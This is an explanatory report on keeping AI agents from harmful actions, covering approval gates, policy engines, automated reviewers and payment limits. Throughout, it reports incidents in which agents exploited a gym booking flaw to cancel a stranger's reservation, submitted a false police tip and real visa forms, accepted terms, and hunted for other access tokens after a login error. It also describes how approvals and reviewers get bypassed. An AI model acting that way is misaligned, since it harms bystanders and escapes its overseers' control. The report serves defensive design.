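The Australian gym incident shows how a single tool can have very different effects. A man named Andrew, who used OpenClaw to book exercise classes, was fourth on the waiting list for one. According to an ABC News report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which worked, and then told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third.

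Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back on the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes its reply that the person was gone and that it had "no way to restore them". They would have to rejoin themselves. Andrew then had the agent write to the booking software's supplier to explain the flaw.

The request to cancel a stranger's reservation probably differed from a request to cancel Andrew's own only in which reservation it named. Cancelling Andrew's is an ordinary part of managing bookings, but cancelling a stranger's takes a reservation from someone who has nothing to do with the agent. A rule that always permitted or always forbade "cancel reservation" would get one of these cases wrong.

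The agent described the cancellation as a test, but it ran the test on a live system with a real customer's booking, so the effect was the same as if it had meant to remove that customer. Andrew had only asked whether the move was possible, and a person in the agent's position could have answered by reporting the flaw without using it.

The action ranks low on size of harm, since the only loss was a place in the queue for a gym class. But the agent could not undo it, and the person who lost the place was an outsider. Neither the Partnership's three factors nor Huang and Zhou's two include harm to outsiders as a separate criterion. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice after the incident comes closer, since it singles out actions that involve other users.

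There are good reasons to make harm to outsiders a separate criterion. Andrew could accept the risk of his agent spoiling his own bookings, but not on a stranger's behalf. The stranger may also not know what happened and so have no reason to complain, while the user sees an apparent success. In this case the agent reported the change as good news, and the problem came to light only because the agent explained how it had made the change. In the earlier calculation, harm to outsiders tends to have a low d because the person harmed isn't watching the agent.

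The case also complicates the question of access, because the booking system let the agent do more than the gym meant customers to do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. A company listing what its agent can do will normally list the permissions it granted, but an agent that looks for flaws in other people's systems may be able to do much more.

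### Forms sent to public bodies

Two months later, Anthropic disclosed incidents that also involved neither payments nor leaks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, it reported that its Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the incidents involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic did not name the organisations, but some have since come forward.

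On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, entered a false tip about a homicide in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and it left the name and contact fields blank. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid it to submit forms.

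Those instructions were evidently meant to name the dangerous actions, but "destructive" suggests deleting or damaging something, and typing a few sentences into a web form does neither. A false tip does harm because the police may believe it. An instruction based on an action's effect would have told the model not to send anything to a real organisation.

*「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes another case. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government application form, but the copy would not open, so the model submitted the form on the agency's real website. The two forms presumably had much the same fields, but filling in the copy would have had no consequences. The assessment that the task was safe depended on the model using only the copy.

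A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police say their system flagged the fake tip as spam and that it never reached the centre that would have investigated it.

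Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security breaches it reported earlier. The known outcomes support this, but the harm stayed small because the police had a spam filter and the visa forms had gaps, neither of which was a precaution by Anthropic. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. A company rating an action's sensitivity should consider the harm the action could do, as well as any it has already done.

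The tip also went unnoticed for about two months. According to a White House statement quoted by NDTV Profit, the incidents were discovered in late September. By then, an investigator who had taken the tip seriously would have had plenty of time to act on it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Other incidents in the report add further kinds of action to the category. According to ITmedia, Claude Mythos 5 needed data from a website that required visitors to accept terms of use, and it accepted them through an application on the same site. Accepting terms can create obligations for the person or company the agent acts for, even if the agent spends no money and reveals nothing. In a different task, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's website and ran its calculations on the university's server after the public tool it had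 been trying to use returned an error.

In a normal week, the office assistant could do similar things, such as replying "agreed" to a supplier's new contract terms, completing a customs declaration or reporting a suspicious customer to the police. The Partnership's criteria cover these actions because they count legal liability as a sign of high stakes. The Berkeley researchers' two examples don't cover them, so a company that treated those examples as a complete list would leave all three to the assistant.

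Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This avoided the problem of sorting actions. That is sensible for a test, which can usually do without the real internet, but an assistant that deals with customers and suppliers can't work without it.

### How well models recognise risky actions

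If an action's effect depends on its context, a language model could judge each action as it comes up. *WebGuard* (2025) measured how well models do this, using 4,939 actions on 193 real websites in 22 fields. People labelled each action as safe, low risk or high risk according to its consequences. An action is safe if its effects are trivial, temporary and immediately reversible, such as typing a review without submitting it or using a site's search bar.

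Earlier collections often labelled whole tasks, which hides harmful steps like the one in the gym case. *WebGuard*'s labels apply to the individual click.

The leading models of the time predicted the right label for less than 60% of the actions and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the collection. Its accuracy rose from 37%, barely better than picking one of the three labels at random, to 80%. The share of high-risk actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%.

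This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about a quarter of high-risk actions unrecognised. *WebGuard* concludes that guardrails for high-stakes uses would need to be nearly perfect.

The results are from 2025, and current models are probably better at the task. They also come from ordinary websites, where nobody was trying to disguise a dangerous button as a harmless one. An attacker would try to do this, so the figures may overstate how well the models would perform against one.

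A model told to fill in a form but not submit it can still submit it by mistake. According to ITmedia, this happened in one of Anthropic's incidents, when Claude Haiku 4.5 pressed the button that submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page to follow. The model apparently meant to follow its instructions. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, particularly as Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times to find rare behaviour.

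Rating actions by sensitivity is hardest for agents that browse the open web, because every site has its own buttons and the company has seen few of them beforehand. The office assistant mostly uses a handful of tools that the company chose. Staff can check what each tool can change, whom it can reach and whether they can undo the result, and can settle the ratings before the assistant is put to use.

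## How are restrictions enforced, and does human approval make an action safe?

The easiest way for a company to stop its office assistant from taking sensitive actions is to add a rule to the assistant's instructions, such as "never pay a new supplier without permission". But only the model enforces that rule, so an attacker who misleads the model also gets past the rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares such a rule to asking the agent to promise to behave.

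Written instructions still help against ordinary mistakes, and several commercial products rely on them. People who can't program are most likely to depend on them, because they write their rules in plain language and the more reliable methods usually need a developer or an administrator.

A restriction has to be enforced outside the model so that it works whatever the model decides. The strongest restriction is withholding the tool or password that an action requires. A policy engine, which is ordinary software that checks every tool call against fixed rules, is weaker because the rules may have gaps. An approval gate, which holds a call until a person or a separate reviewer permits it, is weaker still because it depends on judgement each time.

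### Withholding the tool and the credential

To keep an AI office assistant from paying anyone, a company has to withhold the bank password as well as the payment tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An office assistant that could read files might do the same, so removing its payment tool would not protect the account if someone had saved the bank password on the same computer.

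An agent with overly broad access can do damage even without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live data during development. Read-only access would have prevented it.

Business software can withhold individual actions too. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system that offers the model only the actions that the current user is allowed to take. Each action has a fixed form with required fields, and the company's existing application checks the form before carrying out the action. In a test of 25 tasks on a working business application, the model completed 23 with all the protections on and did nothing unsafe. With some protections off, it completed 17. Precise error messages helped the restricted model correct its requests,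 whereas the less restricted one retried blindly or claimed to have succeeded. The test was small, and Sohail and Haider were testing their own design, but it suggests that restrictions need not make an assistant less useful.

In two of the tasks with fewer protections, the model changed the wrong record. The user had permission to change that record and the form was valid, so the application's own checks allowed it. The office assistant could likewise confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one. Catching this mistake requires asking someone who knows which supplier is right.

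### One payment through a policy engine

Suppose the company does want its assistant to pay small, routine invoices. An invoice for $480 arrives from a firm, Harlow Print, and the model produces a tool call to pay it. Before the call reaches the payment service, a policy engine splits it into fields and checks each one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes ASU, a system for checking and approving tool calls that uses similar fields. The rules in this table are invented.

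| Field | Value in this call | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An accounts clerk | Clerks may pay invoices | Allow |
| Tool | Pay invoice | On the permitted list | Allow |
| Arguments | Payee, account, amount, currency | Deny if there are any others | Allow |
| Amount | $480 | Ask above $500 | Allow |
| Recent payments | None in the past ten minutes | Ask if the total would pass $1,000 | Allow |
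| Account number | Ends in 2291 | Ask before the first payment to any account | Ask |

The engine then applies the strictest outcome. A single "deny" blocks the call. If no field gives "deny" but at least one gives "ask", the call waits for approval. The call goes through without approval only if every field gives "allow". The payment to Harlow Print therefore waits for a person to approve it, but next month's payment to the same account will not. If the model adds an argument that the tool doesn't have, the engine blocks the call without asking for approval.

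Text in the email can't change these rules, because the engine doesn't read the email. For the same reason, the engine can't check whether the invoice is genuine.

The company also has to choose what happens to calls that no rule covers. The safest choice is to deny them, but the assistant then can't do anything new until someone adds a rule. Sending such calls to a person, as in Huang and Zhou's procedure, lets work continue but causes more interruptions. Allowing everything that isn't on a list of forbidden actions is the weakest choice, because an attacker needs only one harmful action that the list leaves out.

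Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present *ClawGuard*, a policy engine that asks the user about any call its rules don't cover. It also drafts rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside, and asks the user to confirm them. They tested it with five models on existing collections of attacks. The models alone resisted at least 92.78% of attacks that used instructions planted in web pages and files, and with ClawGuard they resisted all of them. Attacks hidden in "skills", which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads, were harder to stop. The models alone resisted 57% of these on average, and ClawGuard raised this to 87%. The remaining 13% succeeded even though nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence.

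Rules that a model drafts may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a test of AgentSpec, another rule-based system, in which model-written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints. A user who confirms a list of rules may not notice that some are missing.

The agent and outsiders must not be able to rewrite the rules. Claude Code reads some of its settings from files in the project it is working on, and a stranger may have written those files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), they can't turn on either of the two modes that let the agent work without asking the user about each action.

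### How products ask for approval

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 research papers, 21 agent systems in use and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, to find out how developers involve people in these decisions. Fifteen of the 21 systems require a person's approval before at least some actions.

Most of these systems ask the user to approve one command or tool call at a time. Devin, a programming agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. Other systems ask only when an action would reach outside a sandbox or when a command matches a pattern listed as dangerous. The user can usually approve or refuse the action, and some products also let them edit it first.

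Products also differ in how much detail their approval requests show. Some requests amount to "Allow this action?" with no details, while many show the raw command, which a programmer can read but an accounts clerk probably can't. The clearest displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, come with the less common kinds of request, so people make most of their decisions with less information.

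Developers know that constant approval requests annoy users, but many of their remedies weaken the protection. An "always allow" button permits every later action of the same kind, so permissions accumulate, and users rarely revoke them. A sandbox with correctly set limits is a better remedy. Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. RTBAS, a research system, estimates each action's risk and requests approval only for risky ones. It stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 systems had adopted it.

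### How carefully people read the requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful user would accept them too, so neither figure proves that people are careless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which shows that they don't accept everything.

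By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

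The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get too many requests. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood what they were reading, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm. The projects also weren't their own, and an accountant responsible for a company's money might be more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was comparing the testers with an automated reviewer that it wanted customers to use.

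### Tying an approval to one action

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the request doesn't show what the agent is about to do. Attackers and researchers have already manipulated approval dialogs in released products.

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval is sound only if it is valid for exactly one action and the agent can neither produce it nor write the description on which the person relies. European payment rules similarly require a customer's confirmation code to be linked to the amount and payee that the customer saw, and to become invalid if either changes.

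To meet these conditions, ASU first turns the tool call into a standard description, d, which lists the tool, all its arguments and everyone it would affect. It then computes a digest,

h = H(d),

where H is a function that produces a short code, and in practice a different description always produces a different code. ASU writes the text of the approval request from d and shows it on the user's phone, without passing it through the agent. If the user approves, the phone signs h together with a number that identifies this request. ASU then carries out its own stored copy of the call, once. If the agent substitutes another call, the digests won't match and ASU refuses it.

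For the payment to Harlow Print, the clerk's phone would show the real account number and amount, taken from the tool call. Approving that $480 payment would not permit a payment of $4,800 or a second payment of $480.

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with simpler designs in 27,108 scripted trials. An agent that changed its call after approval succeeded every time when the user's approval covered a whole session or run, but never against ASU. They also replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which the agent gave false descriptions of its actions. A simulated approver compared each request with the user's task. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when it saw text generated by ASU. That 3% consisted of actions the rules allowed without approval.

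The benefit depends on whether the approver relies on the agent's explanation, which ASU also shows, in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated approver relied on it, 54% of the attacks succeeded against ASU too. Removing the box reduced this to 5%, which is a good reason to leave it out.

Confirming an action on the phone worked no measurably better than confirming it on the agent's own computer, provided that trusted software wrote the confirmation text. However, none of the tests involved an attacker who controlled that computer's display. The phone protects against such an attacker, and its signature gives the company a record that others can check.

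Most existing software falls short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval mechanisms in ten toolkits and other systems for running agents. Of the eight they could test for whether an approval was tied to one action, three passed, one passed partly, and four let someone or something other than the approver change the action after approval. They tested seven for a limit on how many requests an agent could send at once, and none had one. An agent can therefore keep asking until someone gives in. Even with ASU's limits on requests, repeated asking succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details.

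They had no human participants, so these percentages depend on their assumptions about how often people overlook things. The evidence that a tied approval can't be altered or reused is stronger, because they also proved it with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. The broader proof that nothing happens without the user's approval assumes that the user decides from the trusted text, that only the phone's owner can register it, and that the approval page shows the same action the phone signs.

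### Automated reviewers

If people approve nearly everything, a second model could review the requests for them. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no system that used a model to judge whether an action served the user's request, although Anthropic had announced a preview of one on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for individual and team customers. On 22 October, it said most of its Claude apps would follow within a week, which extends automated approval well beyond programming.

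In auto mode, fixed rules first allow some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A reviewing model checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. The model first checks quickly whether the action looks dangerous. If it does, the model reasons at greater length before blocking it.

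When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic tells the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode to allow them.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 recent models as reviewers, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The table compares their results with Anthropic's. The tests used different cases, so the rates can't be used to rank the reviewers, but they show how much the results depend on the case and on what the reviewer sees.

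| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's quick check alone, on real actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode's full review, on real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode's full review, on invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, on the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| 15 models that saw the agent's description | 70% | 0% |
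| 15 models that saw ASU's text | 2% | 16% |

Most of the 16% came from a flaw in the test. The messages contained placeholder text where real content should have been, and the models refused because of it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Auto mode's 17% is the most worrying figure because it comes from real work in which Claude tried to do more than the user wanted. There were only 52 such attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The office assistant's reviewer might likewise treat "sort out Harlow's account" as permission to change the supplier's bank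 details.

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and means about 40 calls were wrongly blocked. Suppose ten calls in another 10,000 were dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten and 40 harmless ones, so a person who checked every block would mostly find false alarms. This is tolerable when the agent only has to try again after a false alarm, but it would be a nuisance if each one held up a supplier's payment until somebody looked at it.

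In Anthropic's experiment, human approval added little to the reviewer's protection. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of the rest. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

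Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test can't show how much auto mode's reviewer added. The test does show a benefit from the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

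Independent evidence is less favourable to auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were changes to files inside the project, which the fixed rules let through without sending them to the reviewer. Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests, so auto mode would probably miss a smaller share there, but the reviewer still couldn't stop harmful actions it never sees. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

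### Would fewer requests restore attention?

The experiment with paid testers supports the AI Now Institute's objection that people tire of approval requests until their approval means little. Wang and colleagues accept that present designs demand too much of people, but reply that developers should reduce the number of requests and present them better. They point to web browsers, whose users ignored most security warnings until designers simplified the wording and showed warnings less often.

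They also argue that a better model can't fully replace the user, since it can't know preferences the user has never expressed. This is a good reason to ask the user about unclear wishes, but a weaker reason to ask for permission before every command, since most commands don't depend on such preferences.

Some evidence supports the reply. Claude Code users rejected plans 13 times as often as individual permission requests, which suggests that they engage with a decision when they can see its purpose. But a user may reject a plan because it is inefficient or not to their taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

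Kodathala and colleagues simulated asking a person for approval less often, assuming that each request makes the person more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked about every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, but most of those attacks used actions that no longer required approval. Asking less often therefore helps only if the system still asks about the dangerous actions, which depends on how well the company has rated the risk of its assistant's actions.

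Fewer approval requests would probably not be enough, since the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The requests also have to be presented better. Better requests could plausibly restore attention, but nobody appears to have tested whether people catch more attacks when they see text like ASU's.

Even a perfectly presented request doesn't show the clerk whether Harlow Print's invoice is genuine. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the phone will correctly show the false account number, so the clerk still has to check that number outside the email, for example against a signed contract.

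## How is an agent kept from spending money?

The simplest restriction lets an agent do everything in a purchase except pay. A shopping agent can search, compare prices and fill a basket, and its user then pays on the shop's own page. Similarly, the office assistant, which never has the bank password, can match Harlow Print's invoice with the original order and draft the payment. A clerk then logs in to the bank and sends it.

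The card network Visa calls this kind of arrangement "assisted commerce". The software may recommend products or carry out part of a purchase, but the user must give final approval. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer advice site, tells shoppers to use an agent only for research unless they can approve each purchase and set firm spending limits.

Many shoppers already use AI to help them shop but would not let it pay. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports survey results in which half of Americans say they have bought something with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay.

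Fraud is still possible, but the fraudster now has to fool the clerk as well as the assistant.

### Limits for an agent that can pay

A company that wants its assistant to pay small invoices can open a separate account for it and put in, say, $2,000. Someone who takes complete control of the assistant can then steal no more than that, as long as the account has no overdraft and isn't automatically refilled from the main one. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, recommends such an account to consumers, along with real-time alerts, in the personal finance magazine Kiplinger.

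The company can also cap each payment and the daily total. The bank or a policy engine has to enforce both caps.

A list of approved payees limits where the money can go. It should contain account numbers as well as names, and the assistant must not be able to edit it. A fraudster posing as Harlow Print would then have to persuade a member of staff to add a new account number. The list protects less if it includes an online marketplace, because the assistant could buy from thousands of sellers there.

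For card purchases, the company can give the assistant a single-use payment token instead of the card number. A token is a substitute number that the card's issuer or network can restrict to one purchase, at one shop and for a set amount, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. Without tokens, agents may ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites. Six banks warned about this practice in September, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

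All these permissions should expire. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people grant permissions to solve one problem and then forget to revoke them. He wants banks to withdraw an agent's permissions automatically.

### Why limits must be cumulative

Scripps News advises people to set a maximum for any single transaction, but that maximum alone doesn't limit total spending. Under a cap of $500 per payment, an attacker can make the assistant send forty payments of $490 and take $19,600.

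Suppose instead that the company caps the assistant's total spending at $1,000 a day and takes three days to notice the theft and stop it. The loss can't exceed $3,000. If C is the daily cap, D the number of days until the company stops the assistant, and B the balance of an account that nobody refills, the largest possible loss is

min(B, C × D).

| Limits in force | Possible loss over three days |
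|---|---|
| $500 per payment | $19,600 after forty payments of $490, and more with further payments |
| $1,000 a day for each of ten payees | $30,000 |
| $1,000 a day in total | $3,000 |
| $1,000 a day in total, from an account holding $2,000 | $2,000 |

If a $1,000 daily cap resets at midnight, a theft that starts at 11 p.m. and lasts 72 hours touches four calendar days, so the loss could reach $4,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would limit the loss to $3,000.

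If each payee has its own budget, every added payee raises the total an agent can spend. Dakota, a payments company, therefore makes customers set an overall ceiling on an agent's spending or number of payments before they add a payee. The same rule applies when they replace a payee, because the new payee's budget is unspent. Similarly, if a company runs five assistants with separate budgets of $1,000 a day, they can spend $5,000 a day between them, so the cap should apply to the account they share.

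### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Online shops and banks usually assume a person clicked "buy". In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for proving what a user allowed an agent to buy. Google has since begun handing it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*.

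AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user authorised, rather than on the agent resisting attack. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money how much the agent may spend and how.

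AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Under the current version, 0.2, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into conditions, such as the item, the quantity and the highest price.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the user these conditions. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint.
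3. The software signs "open" mandates containing the conditions. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them. The user can now leave.
4. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket alone. They include a digest of the shop's record, which works like the digest in ASU.
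6. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's conditions and issues a payment token for it.
7. The shop checks the basket against the conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket. Once the payment has gone through, they return signed receipts.

If the user is present at checkout, they approve the final basket directly. A shop that isn't sure what the user wanted can also call them back to confirm.

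AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the financial conditions that a user can set, including a range for each payment, permitted payees and dates, the number of repeat payments and a total budget. In its worked example, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it buys a pair of shoes for $199.

A budget works only if someone keeps a running total. The specification requires whoever checks the mandate to add the new payment to all earlier ones and refuse it if the sum exceeds the budget. But FARIGATE, which sells software for checking agents' payments, says in its documentation that its product only records AP2's budgets and repeat limits and does not yet enforce them. A signed budget of $1,000 may therefore not stop an agent from spending more.

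An attacker might also cause duplicate purchases by making the agent use the mandate for the concert tickets at several shops at once. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent from reusing a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. If they don't, the user depends on the software that controls the agent's signing key to prevent duplicates.

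The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The shoe example gives the $200 limit as 20000, so software that read this figure as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000.

Even a perfect implementation would leave the agent free to make a bad choice within the limits. AP2's designers accept this and claim only that the limits bound the worst case. An agent tricked by a dishonest ticket seller could still lose the full $1,000 if the user hadn't restricted it to certain sellers. The agent also drafts the conditions, so a manipulated agent could propose loose ones that the user might approve without reading carefully.

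AP2 suits shops better than offices. Harlow Print emails its invoices and doesn't sign a digital record of each sale. If it did sign one, and the company had verified its signature beforehand, a fraudster could no longer fake an invoice just by copying its appearance.

### Mastercard's scheme and the question of identity

Mastercard developed its own scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and designed it to work with AP2. It has also contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, so the two schemes are more like parts of one system than rivals.

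Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* reports that European banks have completed controlled purchases with real money. An agent bought from Priceless.com, Mastercard's own site, and passkeys authenticated the payments. These trials show that the technology can complete a purchase, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle an attacker or a dishonest shop.

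The card networks also want to know which agent is paying. Electronic Payments International reports that Mastercard, Visa and the payments company Ant International have proposed shared principles for registering and identifying agents, though each would still run its own checks. AP2 leaves identification to other systems because its designers want the limits to hold even if the agent is untrustworthy.

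Identification helps a shop turn away unknown bots and find out who is responsible for an agent. It doesn't help much against prompt injection, because a malicious email can mislead a registered agent too. Mandates and spending limits are more useful there, since they restrict the agent whatever the reason for its behaviour.

### Spending that does not look like payment

An agent can also run up a large bill without using a payment tool. Suppose the office assistant has access to the company's cloud computing account, and at 6 p.m. on Friday it starts ten machines that each cost $30 an hour. By 8 a.m. on Monday they have cost $18,600, although the policy engine has received only ten requests to start a machine and no payment requests.

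An agent can also spend money by changing a setting. If it raises an advertising campaign's daily budget from $50 to $5,000, the charge comes later from a supplier that the company already pays. A subscription may start as a free trial and then charge $40 a month per employee. That is far below a $500 cap, but for 50 employees it adds up to $24,000 a year.

The company has to limit spending where the cost arises, for example by restricting how many machines the assistant can start or by locking the advertising budget. Keeping a small balance in the assistant's account isn't enough, because the company still owes the money if a card payment fails. The company should also check that a cloud "budget" actually stops the machines, because many only send a warning. When the assistant signs up for a contract, the company can count the full cost against the assistant's spending limit that day.

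AP2 partly covers subscriptions, because a mandate can cap payments, for example at twelve monthly payments. The cap limits what the seller can collect through the mandate, but it doesn't cancel a longer contract.

### Money that agents have lost

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, described asking OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first, although OpenAI had designed it to request confirmation before a purchase. If Fowler had withheld his payment details, Operator could still have reported the price but could not have bought the eggs.

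In June 2025, Anthropic described a larger loss in an experiment called Project Vend. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and the business's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Employees talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A cap on payments would have limited its purchases but wouldn't have prevented the low prices, so an agent that sells also needs a minimum price for each item.

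These losses were small, partly because the agents had access to little money, and neither account shows how often such mistakes happen. Larger figures in news coverage can be hypothetical, like the $100,000 transfer in the Scripps News report. Mauriello predicts "a lot of horror stories" before companies develop the right controls.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer whose stolen card or password is used to take money from their bank account usually loses no more than $50 if they report the theft promptly. But if the consumer gave another person access to the account and that person spends too much, the payments normally count as authorised unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting payments from that person.

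Banks may treat an agent in the same way. Painter tells Kiplinger that if you authorise AI to act, banks regard the result as your responsibility. It is less clear how the Act would treat an agent that followed a criminal's instructions, because Congress passed it in 1978 and its rules refer to a "person". The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, warns that payments by agents may expose new gaps in the Act.

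Credit cards give shoppers more ways to dispute a purchase, for example when goods never arrive or don't match their description. These don't help if an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers the one it ordered, unless the shop accepts returns. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

The office assistant's employer has weaker protection, because the Act covers only consumer accounts. An American business generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. If the company gave its assistant valid credentials, the bank will probably argue that it followed the procedure.

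The position is no clearer in other countries. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* refers in its title to "an unresolved liability question". *HSBC joins Asia AI payments group on liability rules* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the rules in much of the Asia-Pacific region don't clearly determine who is responsible when an agent makes a payment outside its mandate. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a contributor to Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, asks how payment law's deterministic requirements can apply to AI systems whose behaviour varies.

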